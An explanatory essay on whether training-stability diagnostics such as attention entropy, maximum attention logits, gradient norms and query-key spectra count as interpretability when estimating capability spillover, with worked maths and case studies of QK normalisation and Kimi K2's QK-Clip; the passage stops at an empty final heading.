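# Do activation statistics count as interpretability when its capability spillover is measured?

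## What activation statistics, reverse engineering and capability spillover are

An activation statistic is a single number that summarises many of the values inside a neural network while it runs. People who train large language models log such numbers throughout a training run because some of the numbers drift before the run visibly fails. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that teams commonly watch the size of the network's parameters and gradients. A gradient measures how much the training error would change if a parameter changed slightly. The paper also reports that developers of the largest models watch two numbers from the attention mechanism, its entropy and its maximum logit. A number logged to detect or explain instability is a stability diagnostic. Failed runs are expensive. DeepSeek put the rental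 cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million.

Interpretability is the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. Some writers count logging activation statistics as interpretability. Others reserve the word, or at least the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", for work that takes a network apart and explains how its pieces produce its behaviour. The definition matters when people estimate how much interpretability research speeds up AI progress in general, because their total depends on which work they include.

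### Inside one transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

A token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions in a layer like this, leaving out some rescaling steps for simplicity:

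h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream, since every component reads from it and adds its output to it.

An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes that token's query q and compares it with the key kⱼ of each token j in view. The resulting score is the attention logit:

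zⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of components in the query. A function called the softmax then turns the n logits into n positive weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

An attention head takes a weighted average of the tokens' values and adds the result to the residual stream. It "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

### Norm, entropy and maximum logit

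The norm of a vector is its length. For a vector x with m components,

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₘ²)

so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. An activation norm applies this to, say, the residual stream at some layer, usually with an average over many tokens. A close relative is the root mean square, ‖x‖ / √m, which allows comparison between vectors with different numbers of components.

Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, define it for one query as

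H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

and then average over queries, heads and examples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy reaches its highest value, ln n, when all n tokens get the same weight, and it approaches zero when one token gets almost everything.

The maximum attention logit is the largest zⱼ over all queries and keys in a layer or in the whole network. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports it for the first layer, where the values were usually largest.

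The table uses a head with one query and four keys, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. It gives the weights and both statistics for these logits, and then for three changes to them.

| Change | Logits | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Multiply by ten | 20, 10, 0, −10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, ≈0, ≈0 | 0.0005 | 20 |
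| Reorder the keys | 0, −1, 2, 1 | 0.087, 0.032, 0.644, 0.237 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Add ten to each | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.95 | 12 |

In the first row, the head gives the most weight to the first token but still draws on the others, and the entropy is somewhat below its maximum of ln 4, about 1.39. Multiplying the scores by ten keeps the ranking the same but saturates the softmax, which removes nearly all of the mixing.

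### How growing logits can wreck a training run

The dot product q · k equals ‖q‖ ‖k‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so logits can grow because the norms of queries and keys increase or because the vectors align better. Increasing norms seem to be the cause. Wortsman and colleagues traced the growth to them, and *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found the same. Doubling both norms quadruples the logit, and Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this quadratic dependence causes the instability.

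According to *QUEST* (2026), the growth can also reinforce itself, roughly as follows. A longer query scales up all the logits for its token and so sharpens that token's attention. If information from another token helps reduce the training error, training tends to lengthen both the other token's key and the queries that match it. Longer keys then encourage even longer queries, and the attention entropy falls towards zero.

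Saturation can stall a head's learning and also destabilize training. In the four-key example, the sensitivity of the top weight to its own logit, w(1 − w), drops from 0.23 to about 0.00005 when the logits grow tenfold, so small corrections barely change the weight. Zhai and colleagues trained an image-recognition transformer and, partway through, cut the "temperature" that divides the logits from 1 to 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten, as in the table. When they did this during warm-up, the early phase in which training steps gradually get bigger, the entropy of the first block fell to near zero and training became unstable. The same cut after warm-up did less damage, and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy.

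In their explanation, the early cut made the error surface curve so sharply that updates of ordinary size overshot their target. When each step overshoots by more than the last, the error rises and the run diverges.

Large logits do not always make training diverge. Hajra (2025), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, trained small language models on long passages from books and found that 16-bit runs diverged in settings where 32-bit runs stayed stable. The coarser arithmetic was much less tolerant of large logits. Saturation cannot be the whole reason logits grow, since Wortsman's team saw the same growth in a variant of attention without softmax. A common remedy, QK normalisation, rescales queries and keys before the head multiplies them, which keeps the logits bounded whatever the original lengths.

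### What reordering the keys leaves unchanged

In the third row of the table, reordering the keys moves the largest weight from the first token to the third. The head now copies information from a different place in the text, so its output changes if the two tokens carry different information. Yet the entropy is still 0.95 and the maximum logit is still 2, because a sum and a maximum do not depend on the order of their terms.

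Similarly, an engineer who reads an entropy of 0.0005 for the saturated head knows that it attends almost entirely to one token, but not which token or whether the choice makes sense. The entropy would be the same whether the head attended to the right noun or a stray comma. Norms also lose information, since the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 but point in different directions.

A statistic can also change while the computation stays the same. Adding ten to every logit, as in the last row, raises the maximum from 2 to 12 without changing the weights. Huang and colleagues give a real example from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router decides which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. Teams sometimes monitor how similar the router's weight vectors for different experts are. Adding the same vector to all of them can raise the similarity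 without changing any routing decision. Among released models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a router similarity of about zero and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one of about 0.5, but both spread their routing probabilities equally widely, at 94.4% of the maximum entropy.

The reordering argument covers only statistics that ignore position, such as entropy, norms and maxima. Someone who already has a hypothesis about what a head does can design a statistic based on it, such as the average weight the head puts on one particular kind of token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of this type for the heads discussed next. Such a score carries information about function, but only because it was built from a hypothesis about that function.

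### Reverse engineering, with the induction head as the example

Reverse engineering a network means working out which of its parts produce its behaviour and how. The usual comparison is with trying to recover source code a person could follow from a compiled program.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that correlates with some concept and also has a causal effect on how the model handles that concept. A feature is often a direction. For example, if a language model has a direction for "this text is in French", its activations lie further along that direction for French text, and pushing them along it should make the model's output more French. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, MLPs or features, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

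The best-known example of reverse engineering is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "vintage cars" appeared earlier and "vintage" has just come up again, the head attends to "cars" and makes it a more likely next word. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records for each token what the previous token was. This lets the induction head find the token just after the first "vintage".

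Unlike an entropy reading, this explanation predicts that if the earlier phrase were reordered to "vintage trains", the weight should move to "trains". It can also be tested by disabling the head, for instance by replacing its output with an average over many texts, and checking whether the model gets worse at continuing repeated patterns. Entropy will probably be low both for a working induction head when it finds its match and for a head stuck on the first token of every document.

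It is less settled how much induction heads explain in large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported that these heads form at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in the model's ability to learn from its prompt. Its larger hypothesis was that the heads account for most of that ability, but it described the evidence for this in large models as preliminary and indirect. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out that the induction head is only one part of the path from input to output. Other parts of the model have to recognise the repeating pattern and turn the attended token into a prediction. The paper uses this example to illustrate the narrow sense of "mechanistic", which requires causal mechanisms, unlike the broad sense, which covers any study of a model's internals.

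### Capability spillover and the question of what to count

Capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply developers can train them, that results from research meant to explain AI systems or make them safer. The gain may be welcome in itself, but people who want safety work to keep pace with AI capabilities tend to count it as a drawback, because it advances the capabilities that safety work is trying to catch up with.

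Interpretability can produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues group the practical uses of mechanistic interpretability into alignment (getting models to behave as intended), capability and efficiency, and they present better reasoning and cheaper training as benefits of the field.

An estimate of capability spillover would affect several practical decisions. A funder comparing two safety proposals might prefer the one that does less to accelerate AI in general, or might at least want to know how much the other would accelerate it. Laboratories face a similar choice about what to publish, since a result that helps outsiders check models may also help competitors build them. A researcher may choose a different project if the first would mostly speed up training.

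Any such estimate needs a counting rule for which research and which gains to include under "interpretability". Suppose that an engineer sees the maximum attention logit climbing, adds QK normalisation and saves a training run that would have cost several million dollars. She found the problem by looking inside the network, but she did not identify a feature or a circuit, and she did not need to know what any head in the model computes. The money saved is a capability gain by the definition above, but whether it should be attributed to interpretability research depends on the counting rule.

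One view is that counting stability diagnostics overstates how much mechanistic research contributes to capabilities, because it attributes the ordinary engineering of large training runs to the people who reverse-engineer circuits. Another view is that the diagnostics should be counted because circuit researchers and training engineers share tools for looking inside networks, and leaving out the most valuable uses of those tools would make the estimate too low.

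## How published definitions classify activation statistics

Several research groups have published definitions of interpretability or of mechanistic interpretability, and any of them could be used to decide what counts. The definitions differ on whether stability diagnostics qualify. Interpretability is also a broader category than mechanistic interpretability, so the same work can count as the first but not the second.

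### Four numbers to classify

Suppose that a training team logs four things and watches them for drift:

- the gradient norm, which is the length of the vector holding the gradients of all the parameters, so the whole model gets one number per training step
- the maximum attention logit in a layer
- the entropy of each attention head, one number per head
- the spectrum of each head's query-key matrix

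The spectrum takes some explaining. Call the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys W_Q and W_K. Merging the two into M = W_Q W_Kᵀ gives the head's score for token i looking at token j in one step:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the two tokens, written as rows. As Zhang and colleagues explain, M determines where the head attends. Its spectrum is the list of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest singular value, σ₁, puts a ceiling on the logits:

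|zᵢⱼ| ≤ σ₁ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ / √d

A team that logs σ₁ can tell how large a head's logits could become for token vectors of a given length, without running any text through the model.

The spectrum still leaves out what the head is looking for. Take two tiny matrices, one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the other with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), and suppose that the first component of a token's vector marks nouns and the second marks verbs. With the first matrix, a noun gives a score of 3 to other nouns and 0 to verbs. With the other matrix it gives 3 to verbs and 0 to nouns. The singular values are 3 and 1 in both cases. (The eigenvalues would tell the two matrices apart, so a little depends on which spectrum the team logs.)

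### Whether logging a number is interpretability

Barez and colleagues define interpretability as an effort to understand models, not just observe their outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as the use of the scientific method to understand neural networks, in which researchers observe a network, form conjectures about it and try to refute them.

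Both definitions depend on what people are trying to do, so a gradient norm can't be classified on its own. A script that pauses the run whenever the norm passes a threshold doesn't produce any understanding. But Wortsman et al. were doing what Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe when they used the maximum logit to test explanations for the growth of attention logits. Under this wording, much of the research on instability is interpretability, while routine monitoring is not.

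Ayonrinde and Jaburi narrow the subject later in the paper. They write that researchers want to explain how networks generalise, that is, how they use regularities in the training data to handle new inputs. Why a training run diverges is a different question. Barez and colleagues give training more attention, in a long part of their survey, but they mostly ask when features, circuits and abilities form. They also sort interpretability methods into behavioural tests, concept-based methods, input attribution, probing and mechanistic methods. An attention entropy does not fit easily into any of these families because it does not identify an influential input, a concept or an algorithm.

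So there is a reasonable case for calling stability research interpretability, though it sits at the edge of what these writers had in mind.

### Four senses of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. That distinction did not concern training diagnostics, so the phrase's origin is little help in classifying them.

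Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical and two cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in current use. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms explaining how a network gets from input to output, at the level of its intermediate representations. It explicitly excludes describing the structure of representations or correlating activations with particular inputs and outputs. All four logged numbers fall outside this sense, because the spectrum describes structure and the other three at best correlate with problems.

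The broad technical sense is "any research that describes the internals of a model, including its activations or weights". The maximum logit and the entropies describe activations and the spectrum describes weights, so all three qualify. The gradient norm is less clear because a gradient is neither an activation nor a weight. It probably qualifies too, because its calculation runs back through every layer and the word "including" implies that activations and weights are not the only internals that count.

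The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to that community by the lead authors' backgrounds, particularly whether they entered the field through it or through the related AI alignment community. A plot of attention entropy therefore counts if a circuits researcher publishes it but not if a training engineer does. This is a poor way to classify plots, but it might be a sensible way to classify spending, because a funder gives money to people and may want to know what those people will speed up, whatever methods they use.

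The broad cultural sense covers all AI interpretability research, which doesn't help here because the dispute is whether stability diagnostics belong to that field.

Anyone who excludes stability diagnostics for being merely correlational has to apply the same standard to other work. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that current work labelled mechanistic rarely refers to causality. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are auxiliary networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into many separate features, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be non-causal or illusory. A catalogue of features that nobody has tested by intervention fails to meet the narrow technical definition, just as a gradient norm does. Anyone who excludes the gradient norm for this reason but includes the catalogue is classifying work by the community that produced it, even if they say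 otherwise.

Some researchers would go further and require a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work in the field and is not widely used.

### Reverse engineering

Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021. They described it as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers" and compared it to recovering a program's source code. Under that comparison, logging a gradient norm, a maximum logit or an entropy is much like monitoring a program's memory use to prevent crashes, which doesn't recover any source code.

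The spectrum comes closer to reverse engineering, because the query-key matrix is itself a product of reverse engineering. Zhang and colleagues credit Elhage's team with the view that a head has one part that determines where to attend and another that determines what to copy. Someone who uses the matrix's directions as well as its singular values to work out which tokens match which is reverse engineering the head. Logging only the singular values discards those directions.

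In 2024 the organisers of a workshop on mechanistic interpretability kept the reverse-engineering wording but added that researchers often examine weights and activations to identify circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this emphasis, together with the lack of any rule about acceptable methods, helps explain the drift to the broad technical sense. Reverse engineering a network requires inspecting its internals, but many people inspect internals without reverse engineering anything.

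### Four criteria for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the type of explanation it produces. An explanation qualifies if it is:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself, and not the software around it, such as prompting strategies or tools.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities, and not just to abstractions that happen to be useful for prediction.
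- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with "statistically relevant" ones, in which X explains Y whenever P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). Temperature explains ice-cream sales in this sense, and a maximum logit above some threshold explains divergence if runs that pass the threshold diverge more often than other runs. They do not count statistically relevant explanations as mechanistic, so none of the four numbers is a mechanistic explanation by itself.

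However, it does not rule out the research on instability. Zhai's and Wortsman's teams proposed a causal chain from longer queries and keys to updates that overshoot. Parts of the chain may be missing or wrong, but it refers to real quantities and experiments can test it. This looks much more like a causal-mechanistic explanation than like the ice cream example.

The explanation of training instability fails the model-level criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a model-level explanation looks at the network in isolation and explains why its output distribution is as it is. Whether a run diverges also depends on the size of the training steps and, as Hajra found, on whether the hardware calculates in 16 or 32 bits. The explanation is causal, but it explains a training process, so "just correlation" is the wrong reason to exclude it.

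A related test in the same paper, explanatory faithfulness, measures how closely the intermediate activations an explanation implies at each layer match the model's real ones. An entropy reading implies no particular activations, so the test cannot be applied to it.

### Two criteria and a remark about helpers

Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals, meaning its intermediate representations, individual components or learned parameters, and to make causal claims. Making causal claims requires interventions, such as disabling a component or replacing its activations with those from another run.

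The maximum logit, the entropies and the spectrum meet the criterion about internals but not the one about causes. The gradient norm may meet neither. The survey covers a similar case, training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced a model's behaviour, often from gradients. Barez and colleagues say that it does not meet the two criteria, and note that many of its methods use gradients or text search instead of intermediate representations.

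They cover data attribution anyway because it can help mechanistic work, and they remark that other non-mechanistic methods can too. One example is a probe, a small classifier that detects whether some information is present in a model's activations. On its own, a probe shows only that the information is there, but it becomes mechanistic when researchers use the direction it has found to intervene on the model. Attention entropy could similarly help by giving researchers a shortlist of heads that focus on very few tokens.

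Barez and colleagues' classification even includes single numbers logged over training, which they call progress measures. A progress measure is a scalar defined on a model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. The standard example comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and begins to generalise only much later. Researchers reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition, found that it used trigonometric identities, and built a number that tracked how far this algorithm had developed. They computed the number on earlier snapshots of the network and found that the algorithm had grown gradually while performance on new examples was still flat.

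Here the mechanism came before the number, whereas with a stability diagnostic the number comes first and an explanation may never follow. But this difference does not determine what the survey covers. Barez and colleagues also include the local learning coefficient, which researchers can calculate without knowing any mechanism. It measures how flat, in a technical sense, the error surface is around a trained model. One team computed a version of it for each attention head of a two-layer model and found that heads of the same type had similar curves over training, which led them to a previously undocumented circuit. The method has worked only on toy models so far, but it shows that interpretability researchers do accept numbers about the shape of the error surface. Zhai's explanation of instability was also about that shape.

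### Magnitude analysis in the 2026 survey

Zhang and colleagues' survey offers the most support for counting stability diagnostics as mechanistic interpretability. They introduce the field as reverse engineering, then describe six groups of methods for locating the parts of a model that matter, including circuit discovery and "magnitude analysis". They list "efficient training" among the applications.

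Magnitude analysis gives a score to each object in a set. The objects can be neurons, attention heads, rows of a weight matrix or whole layers, and the score sⱼ of object oⱼ is typically a norm or a maximum:

sⱼ = ‖oⱼ‖  or  sⱼ = maxₖ |(oⱼ)ₖ|

Researchers then keep the objects with the highest scores, or those above a threshold, for closer study.

Training teams log the same functions but often use them differently. Suppose a layer has four heads with entropies of 0.02, 1.9, 2.1 and 0.6. A researcher doing magnitude analysis would single out the head at 0.02 and ask what it does. A dashboard that shows the layer's average would display about 1.16, which hides that head. The methods in this part of the survey are meant to identify which objects are responsible for a behaviour, and a single number for a whole layer or model cannot do that.

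If the team logs a score for each component, its statistics formally meet the published definitions. Zhang and colleagues say that the size and distribution of a head's attention scores indicate its role, and entropy summarises that distribution. The spectrum fits their category of static parameters, which researchers score without running the model. Gradient norms fall under a related method, gradient detection, which scores each object by the norm of the gradient of some target, such as the training error, with respect to that object. The usual gradient norm combines all the objects in the model into one number, so it can't be used to localise anything.

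Zhang and colleagues call magnitude analysis a "lightweight heuristic" that shows only correlation, because a later layer may cancel out a large activation. They recommend it as a first screening before more rigorous tests.

Their treatment of training covers updating only a small, relevant part of a model during fine-tuning, and monitoring training runs. Stability diagnostics would belong under monitoring, but the examples there concern grokking and the emergence of in-context learning, the ability to learn from the prompt. They include measures of how structured a network's weights have become and how similarly a mixture-of-experts model routes different inputs. The stated benefit is knowing when to continue or stop a run. None of the examples discussed concerns divergence, loss spikes or collapsing attention entropy.

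This absence probably doesn't mean much. Zhang and colleagues found their papers by searching for terms such as "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Sparse Autoencoder", "Neuron" and "Circuit", and a paper about training instability could easily contain none of them. Some of the work they did include is no closer to reverse engineering than a stability diagnostic is. One monitoring example predicts grokking from oscillations in the training loss curve, which is not an internal quantity. The part on efficient inference includes a method that decides how much numerical precision a layer needs from the kurtosis of its weights, a measure of how extreme the outliers are. It is hard to see why attention entropy should be excluded when weight kurtosis is included.

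The survey's list of papers supports the same conclusion. Of the 27 papers under efficient training, 16 have no entry for an intervention method, and all 16 are tagged as magnitude analysis. One of them is Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads, a well-known piece of reverse engineering. Because the same tag also covers plots of weight norms, we can't use it to tell which of the two a stability diagnostic resembles.

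Interpretability research and stability diagnostics do seem to differ in focus. Zhang and colleagues omit normalisation steps from their equations, noting that these are crucial for training stability but that interpretability studies often abstract them away. Barez and colleagues simplify in a similar way. Stability diagnostics mostly concern scale, which these simplifications remove.

### The verdicts side by side

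The table classifies each statistic on the assumption that the team logs and monitors it but does not use it to test any hypothesis.

| Definition | Gradient norm | Maximum attention logit | Entropy of each head | Query-key spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability as understanding networks (Barez and colleagues; Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Not yet: an alarm explains nothing | Not yet, but yes in a study of why logits grow | Not yet, but yes in a study of why entropy collapses | Not yet, but yes in a study of what the head matches |
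| Broad technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Probably: comes from internals, though neither activation nor weight | Yes: describes activations | Yes: describes activations | Yes: describes weights |
| Narrow technical sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | No: no path from input to output | No: at most a correlate of instability | No: omits which token the head attends to | No: structure without a causal test |
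| Narrow cultural sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Depends on who publishes it | Depends on who publishes it | Depends on who publishes it | Depends on who publishes it |
| Broad cultural sense (Saphra and Wiegreffe) | Circular | Circular | Circular | Circular |
| Reverse engineering (Elhage's team) | No: recovers no algorithm | No: recovers no algorithm | No, but can shortlist heads | No, but the full matrix would be a start |
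| Four criteria (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No: statistical link, and depends on the training data and error measure | No: statistical link only | No: statistical link only | No: no chain of causes |
| Two criteria (Barez and colleagues) | No: probably fails both | No: internal but not causal | No: internal but not causal | No: internal but not causal |
| Locating methods (Zhang and colleagues) | Only if logged per component | Only if logged per layer or head | Yes: one score per head | Yes: a score from weights |

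### Whether a definition can settle a question about effects

One could object that this classification is beside the point, because a method's capability spillover does not depend on what the method is called. For example, calling gradient norms "interpretability" would not make any model cheaper to train.

An estimate of how much interpretability research has sped up AI compares the actual world with one in which that research did not happen, so it depends on which research the definition of interpretability includes. If the definition covers only work on features and circuits, training teams in the hypothetical world presumably still log gradient norms. If it covers all inspection of internals, those teams have to train with almost no information about what is happening inside their models. Both comparisons are legitimate, but their totals would differ a great deal. It is a mistake to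 calculate a total with one definition and use it with another, for instance by treating the money saved through gradient monitoring as a reason not to fund circuit research.

The best definition therefore depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to fund circuit research should count what would change if the grant were refused. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a new stability diagnostic should count the diagnostic, whatever it is called. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that how detailed an explanation needs to be depends on its use, so a crude intervention requires less detail than a guarantee that a model is safe. They still require an explanation to give a chain of causes, however, so treating an activation statistic as a very coarse explanation would stretch their view.

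The objection is right that definitions leave open whether training engineers got any of their diagnostics from people who study circuits. If they did, removing circuit research would also remove some diagnostics, and a spillover count based on a narrow definition would be too low.

### When an engineer acts on the diagnostic

The other objection is more awkward for those who exclude stability diagnostics, because engineers also act on these numbers. If the engineer who sees the maximum logit climbing adds QK normalisation, and her run stays stable while an otherwise identical run without it diverges, she has worked on the model's internals, intervened, and compared the result with a control. Barez and colleagues describe the key distinction as one between methods that only describe and methods that enable interventions, and tracking the maximum logit enabled hers. Taken literally, their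 two criteria seem to count her work as interpretability.

The control run matters a lot. If she had also lowered the learning rate or restarted with different data, she would have a stable run but no good evidence about why it was stable. If she ran the control properly, she can make the causal claim that unbounded logits contributed to the divergence.

She does not have a claim about how the model turns inputs into outputs. Barez and colleagues describe explaining this as the aim of mechanistic interpretability, just before they state the criteria, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense of the term includes the same condition. Barez and colleagues also warn that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind it.

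The engineer should not be excluded merely for changing the architecture during training instead of disabling part of a finished model. The 2022 work on induction heads made a similar kind of change. A one-layer model cannot normally form the circuit, because it lacks the earlier head on which an induction head relies. The researchers altered the attention calculation to supply that head's contribution directly. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models improved earlier. Barez and colleagues treat this as causal evidence about a mechanism. However, the induction-head researchers predicted what would happen if a specific circuit could form more easily, whereas the engineer had no circuit in mind and used QK normalisation, which changes every head at once.

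The objection therefore holds against the literal wording of the two criteria but not against the stated aim. It would have held against both if the researcher had noticed a head with near-zero entropy, disabled it, and found that the model could no longer continue repeated phrases but otherwise performed about as well as before. That work would be mechanistic interpretability by both of Barez and colleagues' criteria, and the entropy reading would be the screening step that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

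## What training reports show about the use of stability diagnostics

Real training teams have worked much like the engineer who sees the maximum logit climbing and adds QK normalisation. Several have described in their models' technical reports how they noticed instability, which numbers they looked at, what they thought was wrong and what they changed. These accounts also show whether anyone had to identify a feature or a circuit in the process.

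### From a diverging loss to QK normalisation

In early 2023, the largest dense vision transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every image, had about 4 billion parameters. While scaling to 22 billion, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) at Google found that at around 8 billion parameters the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, diverged after a few thousand steps. Their paper, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reports extremely large attention logits and near-zero attention entropy, and attributes the divergence to the logits.

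They took the remedy, QK normalisation, from slightly earlier work. Before the head compares a query q with a key k, it divides each vector by its own root mean square:

q̂ = q / rms(q)

k̂ = k / rms(k)

z = (q̂ · k̂) / √d

The query (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). The query (30, 40) becomes exactly the same vector, and training gains nothing by making queries longer. After the division every query and key has length √d, which simplifies the logit to

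z = √d cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The logit can't exceed √d. Each head of the 22-billion-parameter model uses queries with 128 components, so its logits stay between about −11.3 and 11.3. Normalisation layers often include a learned scale as well. Training can then raise the ceiling, but only by raising that scale.

Normalisation only stops a head from producing logits in the hundreds or thousands, so the head can still concentrate on one token. The Google model cuts each image into 256 patches. If one key points in the same direction as the query and the other 255 are at right angles to it, the matching patch gets about 99.7% of the weight.

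Djolonga and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the normalisation, and the loss diverged only without it. This is decent evidence that uncontrolled logits were part of the cause. They then trained a model with 21.7 billion parameters, about five and a half times the size of the previous largest model. A simple classifier trained on its frozen activations scored 74.3% on ObjectNet, a difficult image-recognition test, against 71.5% for the previous largest model. On the more familiar ImageNet test, the score rose only from 89.3% to 89.5%. The diagnosis helped make these gains possible, though the larger model also needed much other engineering.

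Nothing in the diagnosis depended on which patches the heads were attending to, or on what information they copied.

### Clipping individual heads in Kimi K2

Exploding logits became a problem again when developers of language models adopted Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the more common AdamW. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes the problem in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on its mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. The team first trained a smaller model, with 53 billion parameters, using plain Muon, and its maximum attention logit quickly passed 1,000. They write that logits this large usually lead to large loss spikes (sudden jumps in the error) and sometimes to divergence, but they don't say whether either happened in this run.

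They rejected two existing remedies. One of them, a soft cap, limits the logits just before the softmax but leaves the underlying dot products free to grow. QK normalisation did not fit their architecture, which keeps keys in compressed form while the model is in use, so the full keys are never available to normalise. They decided to shrink the weights instead, with a rule they call QK-Clip:

1. While the model processes a batch of text, record the maximum logit S of each head.
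2. Let Muon update all the weights as usual.
3. Compare each head's S with a threshold τ, which the team set to 100 for Kimi K2. If S is no higher than τ, leave the head alone.
4. Otherwise calculate γ = τ / S and multiply the head's query matrix and key matrix by √γ each.

MuonClip combines Muon with QK-Clip. If a head has a maximum logit of 400, γ is 0.25. The query and key matrices each shrink by half, so all the head's logits shrink to a quarter of their size and the largest falls to 100. The two matrices need not shrink equally. In its post announcing the model, the Kimi team gives the general rule, which scales queries by γ^α and keys by γ^(1−α), so the logits change by a factor of γ whatever the value of α.

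The compressed attention in Kimi K2 complicates step 4. Its queries and keys each have a content part and a position part, and the logit is the sum of the two dot products. All heads share the position part of the key, so shrinking it for one head would disturb the others. The team leaves it unchanged and multiplies the position part of the query by γ. They multiply each content part by √γ, so both dot products scale by γ.

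The threshold is only an approximate limit because the rule measures S before the weight update, and the next batch runs new text through the updated weights.

The simplest version of the rule uses a single γ for the whole model, set by the head with the largest logits. If one head has a maximum of 400 and another a maximum of 20, the second drops to 5 even though it needed no correction. The team noticed that only a few heads had exploding logits and switched to a separate γ for each head. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads (about 500 of 3,904) crossed the threshold of 100 at least once. After that, every head stayed below it, and the rule had no further effect.

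The team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and reports no loss spikes. The published curve shows every step without smoothing, except for the very beginning, which the team left out for clarity. This is weaker evidence for clipping than Google's comparison, because the team did no trillion-parameter run without clipping, which would have been very expensive. The 53-billion-parameter run does show that the logits grow under plain Muon. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, a much stricter threshold of 30 barely changed the loss, so clipping seems to do little harm. Neither test shows how often Kimi K2 would have failed without it.

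### Why Muon might inflate the logits

The Kimi team also has a hypothesis about why Muon causes exploding logits more often than Adam-type optimisers. Normalisation limits the size of the token vectors, so the explosion must come from growing singular values in the head's query and key matrices.

An Adam update mostly changes the matrix in a few directions, whereas a Muon update changes it equally in all directions. Muon's updates are therefore more likely to line up with directions the matrix already stretches, where the increases add up. Growth in the two matrices also multiplies, as it does for query and key norms.

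To support the idea, the team compared versions of an earlier model with 16 billion parameters and found that Muon had spread the singular values more evenly than Adam had. This agrees with the premise about the two optimisers, but it does not show that aligned directions make the logits explode, and the team calls the idea a hypothesis. The fix, QK-Clip, would work the same way if the logits were growing for some other reason.

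The rule also depends only on the size of the largest logit, not on how the head distributes its attention. Adding 398 to each logit in the earlier four-key example would give 400, 399, 398 and 397, and the top token would still get 64% of the weight. QK-Clip would reduce these logits to 100, 99.75, 99.5 and 99.25, lowering the top token's share to 35%. The rule would therefore considerably change the behaviour of a head that was not saturated. The small test with a strict threshold suggests that such cases are rare or that training compensates for them.

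### Copying the diagnostic along with the fix

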